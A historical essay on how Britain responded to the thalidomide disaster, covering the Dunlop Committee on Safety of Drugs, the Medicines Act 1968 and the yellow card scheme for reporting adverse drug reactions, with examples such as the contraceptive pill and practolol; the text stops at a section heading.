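# Britain's response to thalidomide: the Dunlop Committee, the yellow card scheme and the Medicines Act 1968

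## How thalidomide came to be sold in Britain, 1958 to 1962

Thalidomide is a sedative that the German firm Chemie Grünenthal developed in the 1950s. It is also teratogenic, meaning it causes malformations in the unborn child when a woman takes it in early pregnancy. The most common malformations are shortened or missing limbs, and some children have damage to the eyes, ears or internal organs. Distillers Company (Biochemicals) Ltd, part of a drinks company, sold the drug in Britain from April 1958 until late 1961, mainly under the brand name Distaval.

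The government's response to thalidomide took most of a decade and introduced safeguards that had not existed when Distaval went on sale. An expert committee without legal powers began reviewing new drugs in January 1964, doctors began reporting suspected reactions on a yellow card the same year, and the Medicines Act 1968 made a licence compulsory.

### The law in the 1950s

British law dealt with medicines class by class. The Therapeutic Substances Act, first passed in 1925, covered biological substances whose purity and strength could not be measured chemically, as the historian Stuart Anderson (2016) explains in *Opportunities Missed, Warnings Ignored*. By the 1960s the law still directly controlled the manufacturing quality of only a limited range of medicines, such as sera, vaccines and injectable antibiotics, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1965), the official record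 of Parliament. The Minister of Health was responsible for the Therapeutic Substances Act, and the Home Secretary for the Pharmacy and Poisons Act and the Dangerous Drugs Act. In Hansard (1960), an MP called this division confusing and the minister called it harmonious.

The government could restrict a drug to sale on prescription under the poisons law. Hansard records that in February 1960 the Home Secretary listed thalidomide among some two dozen substances that the Poisons Board had recommended restricting in this way. Thalidomide had by then been on sale as Distaval for almost two years. The restriction controlled only how patients obtained the drug and required no evidence about its effects on them.

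A new drug outside the special classes needed no proof of safety. Edith Pitt, the junior health minister, explained in June 1962 that the manufacturer decided how much safety testing to do, and the doctor decided whether that was enough to justify a prescription (Hansard, 1962). When an MP asked Enoch Powell, Minister of Health from 1960, how he was ensuring independent scrutiny of new drugs, Powell's whole reply was "I have no powers to do this" (Hansard, 1962). This lack of control mattered more each year as new drugs reached the British market. According to Anderson, nearly 1,000 new medicinal products arrived between 1952 and 1960, of which 118 were entirely new substances.

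### Distillers and Distaval

Thalidomide was attractive because it seemed impossible to take too much of it. Barbiturates, the common sedatives, were known for accidental poisonings, so a safe substitute had an obvious market. Grünenthal's researchers reported in 1956 that mice survived more than 5,000 milligrams of thalidomide per kilogram of body weight, while 300 milligrams of the barbiturate phenobarbitone killed half of a test group. Botting's *The History of Thalidomide*, a chapter first published in 2002, gives these figures.

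Distillers took a licence to sell thalidomide in Britain and the Commonwealth. Its chief pharmacologist, George Somers, repeated the mouse experiments and also found almost no toxicity. He cautioned when he published that the drug dissolved so poorly that the animals might not be absorbing it, and that he had no way to measure whether they were. Some months after the first experiments, he tested a finely ground form in sugar solution, similar to a syrup that Grünenthal had just launched as safe for children, and found it highly toxic to mice. Neither company gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before selling it.

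Pitt told the Commons that the animal tests on thalidomide seemed to have been "done meticulously", and that doctors independent of the company had run the clinical trials. Dickson Mabon, a Labour MP and practising doctor, asked how many of the trial patients were pregnant, but Pitt had no figures. Botting calls the testing superficial even by the standards of the time.

Distillers made safety thalidomide's selling point from its first leaflet, *Safe sedation 'Distaval' 25 mg. thalidomide per tablet* (1958). Later advertising said doctors could safely give the drug to children, according to The National Archives' *Thalidomide and society*. Doctors received free samples to hand to patients, which is one reason nobody will ever know how many people took it. Distillers also sold thalidomide as Asmaval, Tensival, Valgis and Valgraine. Doctors prescribed it mainly as a sedative, and to pregnant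 women for morning sickness.

In 1958 one official body, the Joint Standing Committee on the Classification of Proprietary Preparations, reviewed Distaval. The committee classified branded drugs for pricing and prescribing but did not test them. It noted that the drug might act against the thyroid but, with Grünenthal's marketing literature before it, put Distaval in category N, for new drugs of proved value. This freed the product from purchase tax and made it more attractive to prescribe on the National Health Service. The committee also had a more cautious category, P, which a statement in Hansard (1961) defines as drugs with some evidence of value on which the committee wanted more evidence.

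The same statement shows that Lord Cohen of Birkenhead chaired this committee in March 1961. He very probably chaired it in 1958 too, since a file of the prescribing committee's publications from 1950 to 1953, held in the Wellcome Collection, is already titled *Cohen Committee Reports*. If so, he had presided over a favourable rating for thalidomide before ministers asked him, in August 1962, to lead the Cohen Sub-Committee, their advisers on drug safety. The rating was a judgement of therapeutic value, based on the manufacturers' evidence, but a doctor who saw "proved value" beside a product's name could easily have been more reassured than the committee's work justified.

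### Warnings and withdrawal

The first warnings were about nerve damage. At a congress in Düsseldorf on 30 April 1960, a neurologist, R. Voss, described three patients who had developed it after a year on the drug. Leslie Florence, a doctor in Aberdeenshire, described four more in the *British Medical Journal* of 31 December 1960. They had tingling and coldness in the feet and hands and an unsteady walk after taking thalidomide for eighteen months to two years, and stopping it brought only partial relief. Distillers continued to sell the British product, which by Botting's account had carried a warning of this risk since September 1960.

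The evidence linking the drug to birth defects came from Australia and Germany. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similar limb malformations between 4 May and 8 June 1961, found that Distaval was the only drug their mothers had taken, and persuaded his hospital to stop using it on 13 June. He also told Distillers' representatives in Australia. In Hamburg the paediatrician Widukind Lenz traced a wave of limb defects to the same drug and wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November. McBride's report reached Distillers in London on 21 November. The company withdrew the drug at the end of that month or, according to Pitt, early in December. In a letter published in *The Lancet* on 16 December, McBride put the rate of severe malformations at almost 20 per cent of babies exposed to the drug, compared with about 1.5 per cent normally.

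In November 1962 Donald Johnson, an MP and doctor, said to Powell that 18 months had passed between the first reports of harm in the medical press and the drug's withdrawal. Powell replied, according to Hansard, that the makers had acted within a week of hearing from abroad about possible teratogenic effects. Johnson was apparently counting from the reports of nerve damage, while Powell was counting from the reports of malformed births.

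On the births, Powell's week is about right for the London office, though some of Distillers' staff in Australia had heard the suspicion before that week began. Johnson's 18 months seems too long if he meant published reports, because Florence's letter, which Botting says was the first in print, came out eleven months before the withdrawal. The Düsseldorf congress was 18 months before it. But the MPs had the stronger argument on substance. When Maurice Edelman raised the nerve damage in July 1962, Hansard records Powell replying that such side effects were "not uncommon". The Cohen Sub-Committee's interim advice, which Powell published with his answer to Johnson, was that a new sleeping drug should have no significant toxicity when many less toxic ones existed. By that test, the nerve damage was reason enough to stop selling the drug.

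Thalidomide tablets remained in people's homes after the drug was withdrawn. MPs were discussing some 40 abnormal births by 5 March 1962, yet the Chief Medical Officer, George Godber, did not write to doctors until 17 May, more than five months after the withdrawal. His circular asked doctors to warn women of child-bearing age who might still have tablets. It stressed the name Distaval and mentioned no other brand. Godber wanted to avoid "unnecessary alarm", and noted that the press warning had deliberately called the risk "slight".

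Powell said in Hansard (1963) that the makers had already told every doctor, and that Godber wrote because one patient was found not to have heard. Letters to James Dance, the MP who pressed the matter in May and June 1962, suggest that there were others. One woman, whose baby had died at two months, thought Distaval had been withdrawn only because it caused slight nerve trouble. She still had a supply and would have taken it in another pregnancy. Press warnings could miss such women because pharmacists often labelled bottles simply "The Tablets". Powell defended this practice in Hansard in March 1963 as a matter for the doctor.

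### The number of children

Nobody had a reliable count of British cases at the time. MPs cited 40, then a press report of 700, then "500-odd", and Powell said in July 1962 that there was no sound basis for any estimate. The usual figure later became about 450 births, which the European Court of Human Rights gave in *The Sunday Times v. The United Kingdom* (1979), a case about press coverage of the families' claims.

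That figure is probably too low. According to the Science Museum Group's *Two boxes of ‘Distaval Forte’ thalidomide tablets*, 452 people were living with thalidomide impairments in the United Kingdom in March 2021. That count leaves out everyone who had died in the previous sixty years, as well as the miscarriages and stillbirths the drug caused, though it may include some people born abroad. It was also often impossible to prove that thalidomide was responsible. In September 1962 the medical officer for Woking was already reporting that it was difficult to establish who had taken the drug, because records were missing and neither mothers nor doctors could remember.

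In 1968 Distillers offered 62 families 40 per cent of their assessed damages. In 1973 it settled with a larger group and paid £20 million into a trust. The National Archives puts that group at 338 children, while Blue's *Families fighting for justice* gives 367.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Powell thought that no system of control would have helped. In the Commons debate of 8 May 1963, he pointed out that Canada, Norway, Sweden and Denmark had comprehensive drug laws, yet all four had thalidomide on the market (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 1963). Later writers have looked for earlier points when Britain might have acted differently.

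The most promising early attempt at reform came in 1914. After hearing 42 witnesses, a Commons Select Committee on patent medicines found British law "powerless" to stop anyone selling almost any mixture as a cure for almost anything. It proposed a single responsible department, a register of manufacturers, full disclosure of ingredients and claims, and a special court or commission with power to prohibit a product. The Commons ordered the report to be printed on 4 August 1914, the day Britain declared war on Germany, and the main proposals lapsed. R. D. Mann, a historian of drug safety, later suggested that the thalidomide children were in a sense casualties of the First World War.

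Anderson finds this fanciful. The committee was targeting quack remedies and dishonest advertising, and disasters have continued under much stricter laws than the committee wanted. A commission that had existed since the 1920s might well have asked Distillers for its evidence, but there is no particular reason to think it would have asked about pregnancy.

Ten years earlier J. W. Ballantyne, a lecturer in Edinburgh, had published a classification of disorders of the unborn child that included poisoning by lead, alcohol and morphine. The historian Ann Dally argued in 1998 that doctors had ignored a plain warning. Experimenters had repeatedly shown that drugs can cross the placenta, with camphor in dogs as early as 1817 and with chloroform in women in 1874, but medical students in the mid-twentieth century still learned that the placenta kept out any poison unless the dose was large enough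 to kill the mother. This belief about drugs persisted even after the discovery in 1941 that rubella in the mother could damage the child.

Anderson concludes that earlier action would probably not have prevented the disaster. Animal species differ widely in their reactions, few drugs malform human babies, and in his view the methods for detecting such effects all date from after 1961. Botting disputes the last point. The makers of meprobamate, a rival sedative, had mated rats on the drug and examined their young in work published in 1954, four years before Distaval went on sale. Somers published proof of malformed limbs in April 1962, about five months after giving thalidomide to pregnant rabbits. Botting has "no doubt" that the tests industry adopted soon afterwards would have detected thalidomide's effects.

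Botting was writing to defend animal experiments, but the rabbit result is hard to dispute. Rats are a less certain guide because their embryos more often died and were reabsorbed. A study modelled on the meprobamate work might have shown only small litters, which an investigator could have noticed or dismissed. Anderson weakens his case by reporting that some manufacturers voluntarily tested new drugs on pregnant animals before 1961, so the knowledge was available to a company that wanted it. He does establish that nobody in authority was likely to demand it.

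Mabon's more modest claim, made in June 1962, holds up better than either of the others. Two Scottish professors had just written in *The Lancet* that no system of control could have prevented the tragedy. Mabon accepted that some children would have been harmed under any system, but argued that a better one might have meant fewer. Britain had no office that gathered reports on a drug once it was in use, and an Aberdeenshire doctor with four damaged patients could do little more than write to a journal.

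### A review already under way

The government had begun to reconsider the law before any of this was known. On 7 December 1959 Derek Walker-Smith, the Minister of Health, told the Commons that ministers were conducting a comprehensive review of medicines legislation (Hansard, 1959). An inter-departmental working party of 12 officials was responsible for the review. Two had medical qualifications, three legal and two pharmaceutical. Their task was to "rationalise and simplify the law", with amendment and consolidation to follow eventually (Hansard, February 1960). They invited evidence from 55 organisations, including the drug industry's association, the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists and the Society of Herbalists.

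The officials' study was an exercise in tidying up. Later that month an MP asked Walker-Smith to consider keeping every new drug off the market until some authority had approved it, but Walker-Smith made no commitment. The officials finished in July 1962, by which time newspapers were reporting on the deformed children and Powell was starting to consult his medical advisers about the testing of new drugs. Powell declined to publish the study (Hansard, April 1963), and no bill followed it.

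## The voluntary committee under Sir Derrick Dunlop, 1962 to 1971

Instead of building on the officials' study, Powell told the Commons on 23 July 1962 that he would seek advice on the testing of new drugs from his Standing Medical Advisory Committee. In August that committee and its Scottish counterpart formed the Cohen Sub-Committee, made up of six doctors and two pharmacists. Ministers wanted to know how to ensure that drugs were properly tested before general use, how to detect harm early once they were in use, and how to keep doctors informed.

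### The Cohen Sub-Committee's advice

The members started from the view that no drug is safe in itself. Their interim advice, which Hansard printed in November 1962, gave examples of misleading laboratory results. Penicillin is toxic to guinea pigs but of enormous value to people. Chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, may do no harm to laboratory animals and still poison some patients. Even aspirin makes a few people bleed from the stomach.

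Whether a drug was safe enough therefore depended on the disease. The members would accept frequent adverse reactions to a drug that might cure cancer or leukaemia, but not to a new sleeping pill. In a Lords debate, Cohen later gave figures for chloramphenicol, a case between these extremes (Hansard, 1964). Typhoid had killed about 20 per cent of patients before the drug was introduced, and the drug caused a grave anaemia in no more than one patient in 10,000. He argued that doctors should use it for typhoid, but not for illnesses that did not specifically require it.

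If a drug's safety depends on the disease it treats, someone has to weigh the evidence for each drug separately. The Sub-Committee wanted an expert body to do this before a drug reached patients in a clinical trial. It wanted manufacturers to continue doing the laboratory tests, which it thought they did effectively within the limits of knowledge at the time. It rejected testing by the expert body or any other central authority as "neither desirable nor practicable".

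The final report left clinical trials with the manufacturers too. In the 1964 debate, Cohen defended this against Lord Taylor, a Labour peer and doctor, who proposed a Therapeutic Trials Board. The board would take money from the drug companies, choose the doctors and publish the results, so that no company paid the people judging its product. Taylor thought clinical trials were the weakest part of the system, because few doctors had the time, the help or enough patients to run them properly. Lord Amulree, a hospital doctor, said he now turned down every company that asked him to run one.

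Cohen replied that after a pilot trial on a few patients, a drug often went back to the laboratory for more animal tests or a new formulation. The clinicians and the manufacturer had to consult constantly, he said, and an agency between them would cause delay. He also doubted that companies had trouble finding doctors to try a promising drug. From 1960 his committee on the classification of drugs had offered to advise manufacturers on arranging trials. In three years it received three requests, all for products that earlier trials had not shown to be of value. This suggests that companies did not want official help, but it is little evidence of how good their trials were, because a company content with a poor trial had no reason to ask.

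The government published the Sub-Committee's final report on 4 April 1963. According to the ministerial statement in Hansard (1963), the report proposed an independent Committee on Safety of Drugs with three sub-committees. The Committee would advise on toxicity tests before a clinical trial and on the trials before general release, and would collect information on any harm that appeared later. Ministers accepted the proposals the same day.

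The Sub-Committee still called legislation "urgently required" and said that no interim measure should justify delaying it, in passages that the Conservative MP Peter Emery read to Parliament (Hansard, 1963). The scheme could begin without a statute, but it would work only as far as companies and doctors co-operated. The members also admitted that some firms fell below the standards of the leading ones.

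### The dissent and the government's reply

The two pharmacists, Sir Hugh Linstead and J. B. Grosset, signed a Note of Dissent. Linstead was a Conservative MP and secretary of the Pharmaceutical Society, the pharmacists' professional body. Both men thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. Kenneth Robinson, who spoke for Labour on health, summarised their objections in the Commons debate of 8 May 1963, reported in Hansard (1963). They argued that nobody could be certain the whole industry would co-operate, that the sanctions would be few and weak, and that the scheme might give a false appearance of safety. They also said that no comparable country had managed without a statute. They wanted a single Act that put all medicines under the Minister of Health.

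In a Lords exchange reported in Hansard (1963), Lord Taylor also argued that the voluntary scheme would favour the firms that most needed watching. He said a careless company could reach the market before a careful one that paid for proper tests and waited for the committee's verdict. Baroness Summerskill, another Labour peer, called the plan a "miserable little mouse" and said it was just what the drug industry wanted.

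Lord Newton, the junior health minister in the Lords, gave the government's main answer, which was that legislation on so large a subject was bound to take time and that action on safety should not wait for it. He also denied that a voluntary scheme would be ineffective.

Powell defended that second claim on 8 May by taking the committee's functions one at a time. He argued that doctors would report harm voluntarily whatever the law said, so a statute could add nothing. He could not conceive of a consultant running a trial on a drug that the committee had not cleared, or of a doctor prescribing one that it had criticised, except for the strangest reasons. A company might in theory sell an entirely new drug without a prescription, but Powell thought this very unlikely and expected pharmacists to hold back such a product while the committee considered it. He concluded that the scheme had "very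 effective teeth" and that experience of running it would help Parliament to write a better law later.

The officials' review of the law was already complete, which weakened the argument from delay. Robinson told the Commons that apparently nobody had informed the Cohen Sub-Committee of this. The junior minister, Bernard Braine, did not address the point in his reply in Hansard (1963), and said only that ministers were pressing ahead with both the legislation and the voluntary scheme. In Hansard's *Safety of Drugs Report*, Powell answered only "No" when Robinson asked him to wait for the views of the Commons before acting on the majority's report.

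Emery's own Drugs Advisory Board Bill, which the Commons debated on 17 May 1963, would have created a statutory board with much the same duties as the proposed committee. Braine said the bill offered no greater protection, and the debate ran out of time.

The Bill differed from the government's scheme over warnings. The Cohen Sub-Committee thought that ministers should tell doctors about a dangerous drug, because a committee without legal powers might face legal action if it warned them directly. The board proposed in Emery's Bill would have had a legal duty to warn everyone who prescribed or dispensed the drug and to make its decision public.

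### How the committee worked

Sir Derrick Dunlop, a former professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh, became chairman. In a written answer in Hansard (1963), Powell named the first members as Professors A. C. Frazer, R. B. Hunter and L. J. Witts, each of whom was to chair a sub-committee. The minutes of the opening meeting, listed in Wellcome Collection's *Clinical Pharmacology in the UK Related Documents*, are dated 6 June 1963, seven months before the committee began reviewing drugs.

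A company with a new drug sent the committee evidence on the drug's chemistry, action in the body and toxicity in animals. The sub-committee on toxicity considered whether the drug was fit for a limited clinical trial. The company then returned with its results from patients, and the sub-committee on clinical trials considered whether the drug was fit for sale. A third sub-committee dealt with adverse reactions to drugs already in use.

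The committee considered whether a drug worked only when this affected its safety assessment. Safety and effectiveness were hard to separate for a dangerous drug, since the Cohen Sub-Committee had said that doctors must weigh the risk against the benefit. But the committee had no reason to keep a harmless drug off the market just because it did little good.

Taylor told the Lords in 1964 that he was perfectly happy for Dunlop's committee to assess toxicity, but that he also wanted proper trials of whether drugs worked. Such trials mattered because, according to Cohen, only about half a dozen of the roughly 300 new drugs that had come before his classification committee each year were significant advances. Three-quarters were slight modifications of existing drugs.

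The committee worked informally. Its members were unpaid practising doctors, and a small full-time staff did the daily work. In his 1966 article *Living with Drugs*, the medical writer John Rowan Wilson described staff settling most questions with the companies by telephone and using their own common sense. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970) adds that most of the assessors, the doctors who examined the submissions, had worked in the industry at some time. An assessor who found a submission unsatisfactory would ring the company's medical director straight away instead of waiting for the next meeting. Decisions on marketing took under three months on average.

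Staff who knew how companies worked could probably spot a thin submission quickly. However, this also meant former industry employees were settling questions with the industry in conversations that left little written record. Neither article describes this as a problem.

### Why companies complied

The manufacturers had agreed to submit new products to the committee and accept its decisions. Officials backed the agreement by warning that they would tell doctors about any company that bypassed review. Almost every new drug needed a prescription, so a company that lost doctors' trust would have had trouble selling its drugs.

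In opposition, Robinson had criticised the sanction as weak, but he came to rely on it after becoming Minister of Health in October 1964. In February 1965 an MP asked him to name ten drugs that the committee had recently rejected. He answered that submissions and decisions were confidential unless a company marketed a drug without the committee's advice or against it. He said the possibility of a public statement in such a case would be "a very powerful sanction" (Hansard, 1965).

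This confidentiality complicates Powell's argument, which assumed that doctors would refuse a drug the committee had not cleared. Doctors first had to know that the drug had not been cleared, and in practice they depended on the ministry to notice the breach and announce it.

Companies had other reasons to co-operate. The thalidomide disaster was recent, and no manufacturer wanted to be responsible for the next one. Companies also disliked the idea of a large agency on the American model. Wilson thought they complied because they knew legislation would follow if the scheme broke down, and legislation was "the last thing they want".

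Wilson's explanation cannot be complete, because ministers had been promising legislation since April 1963 whether or not the scheme worked. Robinson repeated the promise in April 1966, while also saying that the industry was co-operating fully (Hansard, 1966). Co-operation could at most delay the law or make it milder, but a company might still have thought that worthwhile, especially as the government had set no date.

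### The comparison with America

Labour MPs had the American drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in mind as a model. Robinson told the Commons in May 1963 that the FDA had prevented the distribution of thalidomide in the United States, and that Congress had since tightened the law so that no company could market a drug there without specific approval. Dunlop visited the agency, but his committee worked in almost the opposite way, with a tiny staff, part-time members and no legal powers.

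Accounts differ on why Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application for thalidomide, held it up. In the admiring account, she distrusted the company's evidence, noticed Florence's letter about nerve damage in the *British Medical Journal*, and asked what the drug might do in pregnancy. A less flattering explanation is that the FDA was slow and had not decided on the application by the time news of the drug's harm arrived from Germany.

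The admiring account of Kelsey fits American law at the time better. A company could start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the Food and Drug Administration objected, so thalidomide would have gone on sale if the agency had merely been slow. Kelsey had to keep finding the application inadequate. She asked for evidence that nobody in Britain had the power to demand, though she did not predict the limb malformations.

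Some American patients still received the drug despite her objections. Cohen told the Lords that the company had distributed thalidomide so widely for trial that 1,270 American doctors had received it and given it to more than 20,000 people. He concluded that early trials should take place at only a couple of centres. In 1960, American law did not require the FDA to approve a drug before doctors tried it on patients. The Dunlop Committee reviewed drugs before such trials, so in this respect the British scheme went further than the American system, which had kept thalidomide off the market, but it lacked the force of law.

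### The record

The committee received 600 submissions in 1964, its first year of operation, including 55 new compounds.

| Outcome in 1964 | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Approved | 386 |
| Referred back to the company | 99 |
| Withdrawn by the company | 32 |
| Not approved | 15 |

These outcomes account for 532 of the 600. The committee approved nearly two-thirds of all submissions and turned down one in 40. Companies withdrew about twice as many as the committee refused, which fits Wilson's account that a manufacturer without enough evidence would usually volunteer to withdraw, like a chess player who sees that the game is lost.

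This avoided a formal dispute and probably made companies readier to accept the committee's view. But a withdrawn drug left no public trace, so doctors and foreign regulators who could have used the information had no way to learn what had worried the committee. The totals also don't show how many of the 32 drugs were dangerous and how many merely had poor paperwork.

The professional staff at the start was two doctors and one pharmacist. With the same number throughout 1964, each would have had 200 submissions to handle that year, or about four a week. The committee members shared the work of judging, but they had other jobs. The Spectator saw it as an advantage that the scheme cost only a fraction of what the FDA did. Some of that saving must have come from having fewer people examine each drug.

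Few companies seem to have bypassed the committee. Early in 1964 the Minister of Health, Anthony Barber, said that his ministry had traced only one case since 1 January, involving two new formulations of a standard drug (Hansard, 1964). By July 1965 the committee had found five drugs, all from different manufacturers, that appeared to have gone on sale without clearance. Robinson attributed all five cases to misunderstanding in a written answer (Hansard, 1965). The committee had since cleared three of the drugs, and the other two were no longer on the market.

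Robinson declined to name the drugs or the companies because he thought it would be "invidious". Five cases in about 18 months is few compared with 600 submissions in a single year, and a quiet approach evidently dealt with them. But five months earlier he had called a public statement a very powerful sanction, and he chose not to make one. Patients had presumably taken the two drugs that never received clearance, and their doctors could not learn from his answer which drugs they were.

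Most of the evidence that the scheme succeeded comes from the people who ran it. Former members praised the committee at a seminar whose proceedings appeared in *Wellcome Witnesses to Twentieth Century Medicine* (1997). A reviewer of the volume welcomed bringing such people together to correct one another, but cautioned that memory is fickle and that the results are as problematic in their own way as written sources. The former members could correct one another's dates more easily than their shared opinion of the committee's work.

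Outside praise adds only a little evidence that the committee worked well. The 1970 article claimed that the committee had not made "a single important boob", but did not explain how its author had checked. That article and Wilson's appeared in the same magazine and made much the same points, so they hardly count as independent evidence. In 1982 the Office of Health Economics, a research body founded by the drug industry's trade association, wrote that the scheme had "operated effectively". This was in its introduction to a study in which the economists Hartley and Maynard (1982) discussed returning to a voluntary system.

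These witnesses best describe the committee's speed, low cost and good relations with the companies, and there is little reason to doubt them on those points. It is harder to establish whether the committee kept dangerous drugs from patients, since the useful evidence would be in the files on the drugs it turned away. When the government set out its plans for a statute in Hansard's *Medicines Bill*, it acknowledged the industry's full support and quoted the committee's report for 1965 in favour of legal backing. The committee continued to work without that backing until 1971.

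## The yellow card scheme, 1964 to the present

The Dunlop Committee depended on reports from doctors to monitor drugs already in use. On 4 May 1964 Dunlop wrote to every doctor in the United Kingdom to announce a Register of Adverse Reactions to Drugs, and on 15 June he wrote to dentists. Professor Witts, one of the committee's first members, had proposed the register, according to the *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* (TSO, 2004). Jeremy Metters, a former deputy chief medical officer, led that official review.

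### The card and Dunlop's letter

A folded, postage-paid yellow card came with the letter. A doctor who thought a drug might have harmed a patient wrote down who the patient was, what drug they had taken and what had happened, then posted the card to the committee. Staff added the case to the register and could write back for more detail. If similar cases accumulated for one drug, the sub-committee on adverse reactions considered whether to warn the profession.

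Dunlop asked for prompt reports of any untoward condition "which might be the result of drug treatment". The committee wanted to hear of every suspected reaction to a new drug, however mild, because nobody yet knew what reactions it caused. For older drugs it wanted only serious reactions, since another report of a familiar minor one, such as an upset stomach from aspirin, would have added no useful information.

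The letter also promised that the committee and its staff would treat every report in complete professional confidence, and said that the health ministers had undertaken never to use the information for disciplinary purposes or enquiries about prescribing costs. The ministers' undertaking mattered to general practitioners because the National Health Service paid for what they prescribed. A doctor who filled in a card was telling a government committee that a patient had come to harm on a drug the doctor had chosen, and the drug might have been expensive or the dose wrong.

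Because the cards were confidential, the committee's staff and their successors did almost all the analysis themselves for forty years, and outside researchers could seldom check it. TSO's review was set up to deal with this problem.

Bill Inman, a doctor who had come from the drug company ICI, ran the scheme. Within the first year, up to 100 cards were arriving each week. In 1967 the staff began storing them on a computer and sent the first confidential feedback to the doctors and dentists who had contributed.

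The committee also sent its warnings to doctors on yellow sheets. In *Happy 50th birthday, Yellow Cards*, the pharmacologist Jeffrey Aronson (2014) recalls that one of these "yellow perils" was the first handout in his medical school course on drugs. It warned that chloramphenicol, the antibiotic Cohen had used as his example in the Lords, could destroy a patient's white blood cells.

### Why a suspicion was enough

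Doctors did not have to show that the drug had caused the reaction, and very few could have done so. Metters's review noted that a new drug might reach the market after trials on as few as 1,500 patients. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, there is about an 86 per cent chance that trials of that size will include no cases. After the drug goes on sale, a general practitioner may see one case in a career and have nothing to compare it with. If twenty doctors each see one case, only someone who receives cards from all over the country can notice the pattern.

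The same openness makes the cards a poor basis for working out how common a reaction is. That calculation requires the number of people who had the reaction and the number who took the drug, and the cards provide neither. Some of the suspicions are mistaken, an unknown number of real reactions go unreported, and the cards do not record patients who took the drug and stayed well.

Yellow card reports alone do not show how great a drug's risk is. If doctors correctly attributed 50 cases of jaundice to a new drug, and reported half of the cases it caused, there were 100 cases in all. The risk was one in 100 if 10,000 people took the drug, but only one in 10,000 if a million did, in which case the committee might reasonably have left it on sale. Sales figures can help to estimate the number of users, but the share of cases that doctors report has to be found separately.

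### Two early warnings

In 1964 the committee warned doctors about monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a group of antidepressants. These drugs block an enzyme that breaks down tyramine, a substance found in ripe cheese and some other foods. In a patient taking them, a cheese sandwich could raise blood pressure suddenly enough to cause a violent headache or, occasionally, a fatal bleed in the brain. The psychiatrist Barry Blackwell had drawn attention to the link with cheese in 1963.

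William Sargant, a psychiatrist at St Thomas' Hospital in London and a leading champion of these antidepressants, protested at the warning. Doctors used the yellow cards to report suspected harm, not recovery from depression, so nobody could judge from the cards alone whether the drugs' benefits outweighed their risks. Doctors could avoid much of the danger without giving up the treatment. The drugs stayed in use, and patients who take them still have to avoid certain foods.

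Ibufenac was a simpler case. Boots sold it for rheumatic complaints from 1966 and withdrew it in 1968, after the committee had received 70 to 80 reports of jaundice. Patients with painful joints had other drugs, so a risk to the liver was hard to justify. Jaundice is also easy to see, and it appeared soon enough after treatment began for doctors to suspect the drug. Boots later sold ibuprofen, a close chemical relative.

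### The contraceptive pill

The pill was much harder to judge. Doctors were reporting blood clots, some of them fatal, in young women who took it. But young women who do not take the pill also get clots, and by the mid-1960s hundreds of thousands of British women were taking it, so the reports could have been coincidence.

Inman and the epidemiologist Martin Vessey therefore started with recorded deaths instead of yellow cards. They collected the death certificates of women aged 20 to 44 who had died of a clot in the lungs, heart or brain in 1966, and asked each woman's doctor whether she had been on the pill. For comparison, they found out how many living women of similar age registered with the same practices were using it. They published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in April 1968. For women with no other condition that made a clot likely, the annual death rates from clots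 in the lungs or brain were as follows.

| Age | Deaths per 100,000 non-users | Deaths per 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 35 to 44 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Women on the pill were between seven and eight times as likely to die in this way. The evidence on clots in the heart was much weaker. The absolute risk was small, at about 1.3 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 younger users and 3.4 for every 100,000 older ones, and pregnancy was more dangerous than the pill for both groups. A general practitioner with 100 younger women on the pill would have waited some 770 years, on average, to see one extra death, and so could not have detected the risk from clinical experience alone.

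The study also gave an early measure of under-reporting, since doctors had reported only about 15 per cent of the deaths among pill users to the committee. They had unusually strong reason to report these deaths, which were sudden, occurred in young women, and involved a drug whose possible link with clots was already in the newspapers.

The cards were more useful for comparing one pill with another. Inman, Vessey and two Scandinavian colleagues compared the reports of clots received in Britain, Sweden and Denmark with each brand's sales. If all brands were equally risky, a brand with a fifth of the sales should have had about a fifth of the reports. Brands with more oestrogen had more reports than their sales would predict. Under-reporting doesn't distort this comparison as long as doctors report the same fraction of cases for every brand (say, one in seven). The comparison would be skewed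 if publicity about one brand led doctors to report its cases more readily.

Oestrogen dose probably did not fully explain why some brands had more reports than others, since one high-oestrogen brand had fewer than its dose predicted and a low-oestrogen one had more. But the link between dose and reports was strong enough for the committee to advise doctors to prescribe pills with no more than 50 micrograms of oestrogen.

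In December 1969 this advice leaked to the press, and women who heard that their pill might be dangerous rang surgeries that had not yet received the committee's letter. The full analysis appeared in the *British Medical Journal* only in April 1970, so for four months doctors had to change prescriptions without being able to read it. The advice was sound and caused patients little inconvenience, since lower-dose pills were already on sale. The committee had planned to tell doctors first and let them tell their patients, which was always going to be difficult with a drug that so many healthy women were taking.

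### Practolol

Practolol, a heart drug that ICI sold as Eraldin from 1970, injured patients in a way that hardly anyone suspected, whereas a danger from the pill had been suspected from early on. Some patients developed dry, painful eyes, and a number of them lost their sight. Others had severe rashes, or a thickening of the lining of the abdomen that could block the bowel. Animal tests had shown none of these effects.

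The committee received almost no cards about eye damage until specialists described the syndrome in journals in 1974 and 1975. Doctors then sent in hundreds, many about patients who had been ill for some time. ICI withdrew the drug from general use in 1975.

Dunlop had set the standard of evidence as low as he could, but a doctor still had to suspect the drug. Practolol's effects often took months or years to appear. Dry eyes are common in older people, and the eye surgeon who saw them was usually not the doctor who had prescribed the heart tablets. A specialist made the connection after seeing a run of similar patients, much as McBride had in Sydney in 1961. After that, the cards quickly showed how widespread the damage was.

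TSO's review links a rise in reporting in the mid-1970s to the withdrawal of practolol, a new drug safety bulletin and a yellow reminder page in prescription pads. In January 1976 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, the Dunlop Committee's successor, began using an inverted black triangle on manufacturers' literature to mark drugs that needed close monitoring.

Inman concluded that the scheme needed a companion that did not rely on doctors suspecting a drug. At the research unit he founded in Southampton around 1980, staff used prescriptions to identify patients who had taken a new drug and sent their general practitioners a green form. The doctor wrote down anything that had happened to the patient since, whether or not it seemed related to the drug. This method could have picked up the dry eyes caused by practolol. It also supplied the number of patients treated, though doctors did not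 return every form.

### How much goes unreported, and why

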